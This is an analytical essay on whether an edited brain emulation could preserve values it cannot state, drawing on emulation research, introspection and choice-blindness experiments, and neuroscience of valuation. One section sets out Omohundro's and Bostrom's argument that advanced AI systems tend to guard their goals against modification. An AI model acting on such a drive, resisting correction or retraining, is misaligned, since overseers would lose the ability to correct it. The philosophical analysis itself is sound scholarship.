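# Whether a brain emulation could protect values it cannot specify

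## What a brain emulation is, and why it might be unable to protect its values

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Many writers call the process of making one "uploading". Nobody has built a human emulation, but philosophers and futurists have discussed the idea for decades, partly because an emulated person could edit their own mind. Someone who did this to remember more or think faster might end up caring about different things.

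An emulation's values are the things it wants for their own sake, as its choices and considered judgements show. Like anyone else, an emulated person might be unable to say exactly what those values are or to identify the circuitry that produces them. The question is whether the emulation could still protect its values while changing itself.

### Scan, model, run

Making a brain emulation takes three steps. First, researchers scan a brain in enough detail to record its parts and the connections between them. The main current methods require chemically fixing the brain after death and slicing it. Modellers then work out how each kind of part changes state as signals arrive from its neighbours. Finally, a computer runs the complete model, connected to a robotic or virtual body so that the mind can see and act.

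*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) defines a brain emulation as a running program that must behave identically to the original brain by copying the low-level workings that cause the behaviour. A program that copies only the outward behaviour is a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. It would also carry over values that the diarist never managed to put into words, including preferences they never noticed having.

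Very little of this requires understanding the brain as a whole, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in the magazine Extropy (1994). Modellers would divide the brain into small units, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, and find a "good enough" account of how each unit responds to the others. If they succeed for every unit, the assembled model should respond to the world as the original brain did, even if nobody knows what the larger structures are for. Hanson compares this to moving an old program onto a new machine, since "one can port software without understanding it" as long as one knows the programming language. Engineers could therefore succeed completely without knowing which of the copied connections make the person generous, vain or fond of the sea.

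The lowest level alone may be demanding. Hanson expected that if an early emulation got a detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, it would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Zanichelli and colleagues list cell types, chemical signals and non-neuronal cells whose importance is still unknown, and they say that inferring what a circuit does from its structure is an unsolved problem.

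Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring maps for the roundworm and the fruit fly, but the largest dense reconstruction for the mouse was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. In September 2026 programmers connected a newly released map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, to video games such as Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and found that most of those with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A human brain has around 86 billion neurons,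 according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

### What a mind made of software could do

Hanson assumed that an emulated brain's complete state could be cheaply read out and written back in. This would give an emulation abilities that no biological person has. It could save a backup and restore it after an accident. It could travel over a communication line, or run many times faster than a brain. Someone could start a second copy from the same state, and the two would be the same mind at that instant, then diverge as their experiences differed. Like any program, an emulation could also pause between steps and resume later with no sense of a gap.

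An emulation could also change itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explicitly allows for this in its definition of an emulation, and lists "self-modified cognition" among the things that would make an emulated person dangerous. An edit is a deliberate change to the emulated circuitry or its parameters. Ordinary learning also changes circuitry, but slowly and through mechanisms that brains have always used, whereas an edit could enlarge someone's working memory in an afternoon. A careful emulation would presumably first save a reference copy, an unedited version of itself to compare with later ones.

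Hanson did not expect much editing at first. If people can build emulations without understanding brains, then for a while they will not know how to redesign them, and he thought the "upload era" would end roughly when they learned. Cruder changes could come sooner. Hanson imagined investors using the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or even torture, on emulated workers and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point until suitable values came out. He did not recommend this, but thought someone would probably do it if it worked. The awkward period for an emulation that cares about its values seems to be when people know enough to change a brain but too little to foresee everything the change will do.

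### Why a mind would want to keep its values

Goal preservation means keeping one's present values in one's future selves. The best-known argument for expecting it is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect their goals from modification. Omohundro counts this among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

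An agent judges every action by what it wants now, and changing what it wants is itself an action. Let U be the agent's present goal and V the goal it would have after the change. A later self with goal V will choose the plan it expects to score highest on V, but the agent now scores that plan on U. The plan can score no better on U than the one a later self with goal U would choose, because that self chooses whatever scores highest on U. So if both selves have the same options and beliefs, and the change of goal affects the world only through the plans they choose, replacing U with V never improves the result as measured by U and will usually make it worse.

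Omohundro gave an everyday example in a 2007 talk. A person deciding whether to try crack cocaine can picture the addict they might become, perhaps blissful by the addict's own standards, and still recoil, because they are judging by their current standards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The agent then works against its old goal, which is worse than merely failing at it. The same talk includes a warning that closely fits an emulation. An edit that makes a system more capable brings benefits for the rest of the system's existence, but the damage from an edit that subtly shifts its goals lasts just as long.

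Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reason applies only to final goals, which the agent wants for their own sake, and the agent should still revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom adds that for software this motive may be more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies has little reason to preserve any one running instance, so keeping the same goals might be a large part of what survival means for it.

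Both authors list exceptions, mostly cases where a goal matters for reasons other than the plans it produces. If rivals can read an agent's goals, the agent may benefit from acquiring a real desire to retaliate, because that desire deters attacks. If storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part will ever justify, the agent may delete it. Bostrom also mentions agents that have wishes about their own goals, as humans do. Someone who wants to become more compassionate has a value that involves changing their other values. For such a person, goal preservation has to mean that their values change only in ways they would endorse.

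Bostrom also argues that most agents have reason to improve their own intelligence, because better reasoning would help them get what they want. An emulation would have a motive to edit itself and a motive to keep its values, and these conflict if it cannot tell which edits would change its values.

### Where the case fits human minds badly

This reasoning assumes an agent whose goal could be written down as a formula, and humans do not obviously have such a goal. In the passage of "The Basic AI Drives" that opens the discussion thread *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, Omohundro considers a system whose objectives are "only implicit in the structure of a complex circuit or program" and concludes that later modifications are unlikely to preserve them. He took this as a reason for machines to make their goals explicit, advice that recurs in *Rational agents have universal drives*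 (2013). An emulated person would be an extreme case, because their values would exist only in how the circuitry works and no programmer would ever have written a specification of them.

The person who began the thread is sceptical for a different reason. They doubt that a system without an explicit goal would stabilise anything; it might carry on acting half haphazardly, however powerful it became. Another participant says that no human would accept any single function as the whole of what they care about. These objections somewhat weaken the prediction that every capable mind will guard its goals. They have less bearing on the question about emulations, because plenty of people do care whether they will still love their children or keep their faith in ten years, and one can ask whether those people could get what they want.

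Bostrom notes that people often seem content to let their values drift, meaning that the values change cumulatively over time or over many edits. He suggests that this may be because people "do not know precisely what they are". His example is a couple who do not much like children but decide to have one, even though they may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom distinguishes this from merely revising one's beliefs about one's values, which everybody should want to be able to do. A person who does not know precisely what they value may find this distinction hard to apply, since "I have changed" and "I have found out what I wanted all along" can feel much the same.

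His suggestion is also a guess about people's attitude to drift, which he hedges with "might". Even if people don't mind their values drifting, it doesn't follow that they would be unable to resist it if they did.

Bostrom says that a high-fidelity emulation of a human brain might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement to superhuman intelligence. He warns that the values could easily become corrupted during uploading, later operation, or enhancement, depending on how people carry out the process. He doesn't explain how this would happen, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a mechanism. He argues that the brain's parts evolved to work with one another as they are, and that upgrading one disrupts the rest.

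### The argument in six steps

Taken together, these remarks suggest an argument that goes further than either author does:

1. The emulation wants to keep its present values.
2. Those values are implicit in its circuitry.
3. Neither introspection nor inspection of the circuitry shows which features carry them.
4. Edits made for other purposes can alter those features.
5. A mind can guard only what it can specify.
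6. So the emulation cannot guard its values.

The first step is best read as a condition, since some emulations will not care and the argument does not apply to them. The second step follows fairly directly from how Hanson's recipe works, although a person may also have promises, letters or a creed that record some of their values in words.

Step 3 contains two separate factual claims. The first is introspective opacity, meaning that a mind lacks direct access to the processes that produce its choices and values. The second is that outside observers don't understand those processes either. Hanson's point supports this second claim at first, because the first emulation could run without anyone knowing what any large piece of it does. It is unclear how long that ignorance would last, since researchers could study a running emulation far more freely than they can study a living brain.

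Step 4 is the claim that edits can have side effects on values. A side effect is any change in values or abilities that an edit causes but was not meant to cause. The claim leaves open how often this happens and how large the changes are. It would not apply to an emulation that never edited itself, though learning and age would still affect that emulation as they do everyone.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, a claim about what guarding something requires, which Omohundro and Bostrom do not assert. The claim is open to doubt because, as one participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* points out, a person can construct a composite number without ever stating its factors. Similarly, a clerk who copies out 91 preserves the fact that it is 7 times 13, even if the clerk has never heard of factors. But if the clerk changes the last digit for some unrelated reason and writes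 97, the number is now prime, and the clerk will not know that anything has been lost. Properties that nobody has specified therefore survive copying but can be lost unnoticed in editing. Another participant replies that a successor's goals need not be stated explicitly, and only have to be close enough to the original's. That is right, but an emulation would also want grounds for believing that they are close enough.

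### Three senses of "specify"

The word "specify" in step 5 can mean at least three things. Suppose Anna, now an emulation, is loyal to an old friend, Ben.

She might specify her loyalty in words. "I stand by my friends" is a start, but it doesn't settle whether she would lie to the police for Ben or lend him money for the fifth time. She could probably answer each question as it came up, and her answers would soon go beyond any sentence she had written beforehand.

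She might instead locate her loyalty, by finding the connections and settings in her circuitry that make her loyal to Ben and that, if changed, would make her indifferent to him. She would need to do this to tell an engineer to edit anything except that circuitry. Locating loyalty is quite different from stating it, since a technician could conceivably find the circuitry without being able to say what loyalty requires, and Anna could write a wise essay on friendship without knowing where in her brain her loyalty comes from.

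Or she might recognise it in behaviour. If Anna sees a version of herself hear that Ben is in hospital and go back to her crossword, she will know at once that something is wrong, even without a definition or a map. But she has to see a case that reveals the problem, and her judgement has to be working when she sees it. It may not be if the Anna who is judging has already been edited.

Under step 3, Anna lacks the first two, because introspection does not give her a full statement of her loyalty and inspection does not give her its location. But she may still be able to recognise loyalty when she sees it, or notice when it is missing. If recognising a value counts as specifying it, the conclusion does not follow from steps 3 and 5, because Anna may still be able to specify her loyalty in that sense. If it does not count, step 5 needs a separate argument that recognition is no use for guarding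 a value, since a person who cannot describe a friend's face can still recognise that someone at the door is a stranger and keep them out.

### Impossible or only unreliable

The conclusion that such a mind "cannot guard" its values has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, no precaution protects its values at all. On the weak reading, precautions help but are unreliable, because each edit leaves some chance of a change to its values that the mind neither foresees nor corrects.

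Omohundro and Bostrom support only the second. "Unlikely to preserve" expresses a probability and applies to systems that have done nothing to protect themselves. "Could easily become corrupted" is qualified as depending on the procedure. Showing that protection is impossible requires the strongest version of step 5, which would have to cover recognition as well as words and maps, along with any safeguard that works without specifying anything.

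Even the weak conclusion may be a serious problem. Suppose each edit has an independent one percent chance of permanently altering some value. The probability that every value survives a hundred edits is then 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the chance per edit is one in a thousand, the probability is about 90 percent. These figures are invented and real edits would hardly be independent, but an emulation that expects to keep improving itself for centuries would need a risk per edit far lower than either.

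## How much people can tell about their own values by introspection

An emulation would start with the original person's ability to introspect. Psychologists have tested this ability for about fifty years, usually by asking people why they chose something and comparing the answer with what the experimenters know about the choice. The results bear on introspective opacity, the first claim in step 3, but they conflict, partly because people can know what they care about without knowing what caused a particular choice.

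### What people think influenced them

The best-known case for pessimism about introspection is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people who are asked for a reason look for a plausible cause and report it, and they are right only when it happens to be the real one.

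In one of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked worried by the question.

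In another study, 81 students learned a list of word pairs and then said what came to mind for various categories. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the category was detergents. Across eight such prompts, learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but almost none mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

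People also named factors that had made no difference. In a third study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers found the scene about equally moving with or without it, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it made the scene more moving.

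Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most informative experiment. They had women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

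The two groups gave very similar answers. For liking, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. For intelligence, the readers reached 0.94, but the outsiders reached 0.98, presumably because everyone in a culture learns what is supposed to make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

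Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. They also acknowledged that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, replying in 1978, objected that the subjects had no way to know what had influenced them. The experiments measured influence by comparing groups, and each subject usually belonged to only one group. A student who read the full scene from *Rabbit, Run* could not also read the shorter version for the first time and compare.

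A woman in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study who said she picked a pair for its quality may have been right about what she was looking for. She wanted good stockings and the pair on the far right looked best to her, but she did not know that its position had affected how it looked. A tendency to favour the right-hand end of a table is hardly one of her values. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their evidence is mostly about how people form judgements, so someone could accept all of it and still think that people know fairly well what they value.

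### Defending a choice one never made

Later experiments cast more doubt on that view. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

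Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to 26 percent at most. Participants did not detect more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. They explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and certainty as choices they had made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few praised the smile of the woman they had chosen while holding a picture of a solemn one. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

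*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. It has an advantage over the older experiments, which could only compare groups, because swapping a photograph lets the experimenter catch a particular person giving a reason that cannot have been the real one.

Picking a face in a few seconds hardly expresses a value, but *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a slip bearing some of the statements stuck there and came off the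 page, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants corrected 47.2 percent of the reversals, either straight away or in the interview afterwards, but 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53 percent had argued unmistakably for the opposite view at least once. Participants were more likely to catch a reversal if their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31.4 percent of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no better at catching reversals.

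In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether an opinion that someone briefly defends lasts. They asked 140 people to rate political statements on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give reasons. Participants corrected 48.4 percent of the altered answers. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

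When people had accepted an altered answer, their new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one 73 percent of the time a few minutes later, and 41 percent of the time a week later. For answers that the tablet had not altered, the figures were 11 and 12 percent. Giving reasons made the immediate shift about ten points larger on a 100-point scale. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. In it, people who did well on a short reasoning test corrected more of the alterations, but politically involved people did not.

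When participants rated the statements again minutes later, the answers nobody had tampered with shifted by only about one point on average, so these participants did have fairly stable opinions. But they could not reliably tell when a record of those opinions was false, and some came to believe the false record. The same weakness would be a problem for an emulation that planned to consult notes about what it used to value.

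Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that had a similar result without tricking anyone about their answers. High-school students who held the same view about bussing children to integrate schools joined a discussion with a well-prepared student who argued against that view. Most of those who had favoured bussing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their earlier opinion, reminding them that the original forms had been kept. On average, these students remembered having opposed bussing all along. None said that the discussion had changed their mind.

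### Whether people really miss the swap

Choice blindness experimenters usually count a swap as unnoticed if the participant doesn't object during the experiment or afterwards, but people can notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments in which a total of 64 people chose between pictures on a screen while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, the computer showed the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials. Participants' pupils widened after wrong pictures whether or not they reported them, and participants had often noticed a swap without mentioning it. The researchers conclude that people usually detect the mismatch but hesitate to speak up.

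Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, also found evidence of that hesitation to report mismatches. In three experiments, they gave participants hints that the experimenter was competent or incompetent. The less reliable the experimenter seemed, the more mismatches participants reported. Presumably it is easier to say "that isn't the one I picked" to someone who seems incompetent.

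These findings make it hard to treat the 13 percent from 2005 as a measure of how badly people know their own preferences. But they do not rule out the effect. A person's pupils can widen at something they never consciously notice, and in the first pupil experiment only 11 people provided data on swaps that they did not report at all. Politeness also does not easily explain what Strandberg and colleagues found a week later. Someone who privately knew that the tablet was wrong had little reason to repeat its answer on a new sheet of paper, except perhaps a wish to seem consistent.

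People may be easiest to mislead about the things they feel least sure of. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* proposes a similar account to reconcile confabulation, the sincere invention of reasons, with the evidence that people often do know what drives their decisions. The political experiment fits this account reasonably well. Participants had given an average confidence of 70 out of 100 to the answers they later corrected, and 56 to those they let pass. If the account is right, a person's firmest values would be safer from this error than their opinion on who should run Swedish schools, though the missed reversals at the ends of the moral scale suggest they would not be entirely safe.

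### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a general theory on findings like these, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He holds that people understand their own minds with the same faculty they use to understand others, and that this faculty receives only sensory information, including mental images, inner speech and bodily feelings as well as sights and sounds. On his account, people cannot observe their own beliefs, intentions or decisions directly and have to infer them from this information.

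On this theory, Anna knows that she is loyal to Ben in much the same way her sister does, from having seen Anna turn up when he needed her. Anna also has evidence that her sister lacks, such as the lurch in her stomach when she hears that he is ill and the words "I must ring him" going through her head. She interprets all this so quickly that it feels like simply knowing. If the evidence misleads her, her false conclusion will feel just the same, which would explain why people in the photograph experiment defended the wrong face so fluently.

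Critics can accept these experiments and still reject the theory, because confabulation shows only that people sometimes interpret themselves, not that they always do. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have argued that the mind has a separate mechanism for detecting its own states. People might use that mechanism for a simple question such as "Do you want to go?" and fall back on interpretation for "Why do you want to go?" Carruthers replies that a theory with two methods ought to predict when people will use each, whereas his own predicts errors wherever the available cues are misleading. That is a fair demand, but a two-method theory that doesn't yet meet it could still be true.

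This dispute matters less for an emulation than one might expect, because Carruthers claims that self-knowledge is indirect, and indirect knowledge can be accurate. A doctor who infers an infection from a blood test is usually right, even without seeing the bacteria. Even if the theory is correct, Anna may know very well that she is loyal, and she will be wrong mainly where she has little evidence or where someone has tampered with it.

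Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, makes a narrower case, notably in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008). He argues that people often misjudge their own current conscious experience, although many philosophers had thought such judgements especially secure, and he does not offer a single theory of how self-knowledge works. For example, people tend to believe that they see a wide area clearly at any moment, and are surprised by how little they can make out away from the point they are looking at. They also disagree confidently about whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond words and images, and may be unsure what their present emotion feels like. If Anna is often wrong about what she feels, she has a worse starting point for working out what she values.

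The strongest reply to Schwitzgebel is that he has chosen the hard cases. People seem to report accurately on a toothache or a bright red patch in front of them, and their disagreements about thinking may come from vague words or real differences between minds. People also discover the mistake about vision by attending more carefully to their experience, so introspection helps to correct it. Schwitzgebel therefore has a good argument against trusting every introspective report, but a weaker one against trusting careful answers to simple questions. Questions about a person's own values may not be simple.

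### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

The strongest evidence for accurate self-knowledge comes from a method that replaces the general question "why?" with specific ones. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how much each feature of an option had counted in their choices, and compared the answers with the weights inferred from those choices.

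Each participant made 100 choices between two options, such as two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, including its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the standard model of such a choice, a person gives each attribute a weight w and each home a score a on each attribute, and the value of home A is

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉.

The person tends to choose the home with the higher total, so their choices constrain the weights, which nobody observes. Suppose only size and kitchen matter, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.8 and 0.1. Someone with weights of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen values A at 0.555 and B at 0.62, and should choose B. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on each values A at 0.70 and B at 0.45, and should choose A. One choice therefore rules out some combinations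 of weights, and a computer can search for the combination that best fits all 100 choices.

Nisbett and Wilson mention several older studies with similar comparisons, in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists reported with some accuracy how much weight they gave each attribute. They suggest that these experts were just reciting their training. Morris and colleagues object that the early researchers assumed everyone weighted and added up all the attributes, so they also fitted models of three common shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, counting all the relevant attributes equally, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Across their studies, only 40 percent of people used the full weighted sum.

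After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. They then calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights. They did this for two versions of the task with homes and one with real films, in which participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked.

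To apply the standard that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, they also recruited observers. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant, then tried to name that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The original participants got no such bonus. The average correlations were as follows, with the observers' figures calculated from the gap that the researchers report:

| Whose reports | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
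|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Participants who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Paid observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

The second row matters because a person who decides everything on one attribute can score a perfect 1 by naming it, and around half the people choosing homes did so. Removing them lowered the averages only slightly. Participants reported their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35 and 47 percent described their overall method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

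These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80. The senior faculty among them, who had presumably studied the pessimistic literature longest, predicted 0.32.

The observers' results suggest that participants drew on something besides their choices and common knowledge about what people like in a home. Rather than introspecting directly, they may have remembered earlier choices from their own lives or relied on accurate theories about themselves, such as "I can't stand a small flat". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Carruthers could also point out that participants, unlike the observers, had inner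 speech and small feelings of attraction from a hundred trials to interpret. The experiment shows that people know more about their own weights than an observer can tell from their choices, but it doesn't show how they know it.

Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to the emulation's problem. Subtle visual cues can alter how people weigh attributes, and researchers could test whether people who have seen such cues can report how their weights changed. People could hardly do that from theories they already held about themselves, so accurate reports would suggest that they can track at least small changes in what drives their choices.

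There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the existing results. The choices were artificial and low-stakes, with everything that mattered laid out in a table. The modelling rests on the assumptions that people kept the same weights throughout and that one attribute did not alter the importance of another. People may also have less insight into their social choices, where they have a motive not to see their own prejudices. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their scores on questionnaires about how insightful they were did not predict it, so feeling sure that you know your own mind is not much evidence that you do.

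### How far a person could specify their values

Morris and colleagues give some support to the idea that people can specify values in words. An emulated Anna could probably say, with useful accuracy, that she cares more about light than about floor space. But the researchers gave participants a list of nine attributes and asked only how much each had counted, and nobody can give Anna a complete list of what she cares about. She might rate loyalty and honesty quite accurately and never think to mention that she needs to feel useful.

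The values that matter most to her may also be less like weights. She might give up some light for a bigger kitchen, but refuse to betray Ben whatever she was offered, or find out what would persuade her only when someone offers it. Research on moral and political opinions is closer to such values, and people seem to know themselves less well there, although rating one sentence about email surveillance is a poor proxy for a lifelong loyalty. The safest conclusion is that people can state part of what they value and are likely to leave gaps they cannot see.

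These results don't help Anna locate a value in her circuitry. A person who correctly reports a weight of 0.75 on size hasn't identified the neurons or connections that produce it, and none of these experimenters asked participants to do so. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can introspect even on the next level down, such as which of two standard mechanisms the brain uses to accumulate evidence before a choice. Step 3's claim about introspection therefore holds when the task is to tell an engineer what to leave alone. It goes too far only if it means that people cannot describe their values at all.

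Choice blindness matters most for whether people can recognize their own values. People who had no reason to expect a trick missed about half of the reversals in their moral and political answers. An emulation that had just edited itself would have good reason to look for errors, and Johansson and colleagues say they have no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swapped faces at once if that had been the task. But all these participants were judging altered records with unaltered minds. An edit may instead change the emulation's mind while leaving its records accurate. Being on guard may then help less, because the emulation could be like neurological patients who do not notice changes in themselves.

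## What a complete copy of the wiring reveals about values

Anna cannot tell by introspection which of her connections make her loyal to Ben. But as an emulation, she could open a file listing every connection, its strength, and the current state of every cell, which no living person can do. Neuroscientists have always worked with much less, usually a few thousand neurons at most or a coarse picture of the whole brain.

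Anna could have the file without knowing where in it to find her loyalty. But she would at least know where to start looking, because neuroscientists have spent decades studying how brains assign value to things.

### How brains work out what something is worth

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices showed how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. A monkey might take one drop of its favourite juice over two drops of the other, but switch when offered four. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices, and others in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on which side the juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look. These neurons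 seem to track something like the total value V(A) that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes.

Animals have to learn much of what an option is worth. In the standard account, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out in 1997, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

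Here r is the reward just received, V(now) and V(next) are the predicted values of the present and next situations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The brain corrects its prediction by adding αδ to V(now), where α is the speed of learning. Suppose a bell has a predicted value of 0, juice worth 1 follows it, and nothing comes after. If α is 0.2, the error δ is 1 and the bell's value rises to 0.2. Next time the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After many rounds the bell's value is nearly 1, and the juice itself causes hardly any dopamine response. The brain stores this value by changing the strengths of many synapses, especially in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex.

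This formula takes r as given. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which monitor hunger, thirst, temperature and the like, do much to make juice rewarding. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) showed how these drives can override what an animal has learned. Their rats learned that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, before they had tasted salt while deprived of it. Someone who had read the lever's learned value from the rats' synapses the day before would have predicted that they would avoid it.

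### How far the signals spread

Functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, shows value signals in people too. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 such studies. Activity rose with the value of both money and other rewards, such as food, in the ventral striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Other regions, including the anterior insula, showed both positive and negative effects of value more often than expected by chance. Those regions may respond to how much is at stake, whether good or bad.

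Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, objected that pooled studies of this kind mix value with pleasure, wanting and the satisfaction of getting a reward. They included only studies that measured value with the same auction, 24 in all with 731 participants. A participant bids for an item, a computer draws a random price, and the participant buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. Participants do best to bid the most they are willing to pay. Someone willing to pay £3 who bids £2 will miss the item when the price is £2.50, and if they bid £4 they may have to pay £3.50.

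They expected to find fewer regions involved under this stricter definition than earlier studies had suggested, but they still found a network: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum on both sides, and three other areas on the right side of the brain. Most of the 24 studies used food or small consumer goods, which are very different from friendship. In one, though, people bid on someone else's behalf, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was again involved.

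Even one of the core regions tracks more than value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an experiment with 18 people in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value alone, but activity in the ventral striatum also followed salience, meaning how much a prospect stands out, whether good or bad. The brain scans in such experiments also show little about individual cells, since each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

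Recordings from individual cells in mice suggest that the relevant activity spreads much further. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports recordings by twelve laboratories of 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, taken while 139 mice made decisions about what they saw. Responses to getting and consuming a reward were widespread, and activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that the mice's expectation of where the next image would appear showed up in at least 20 to 30 percent of regions, including an early relay for vision and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. However, an expectation is not a value, and a neuron that fires when a mouse gets a drink may be responding to the licking rather than to the reward.

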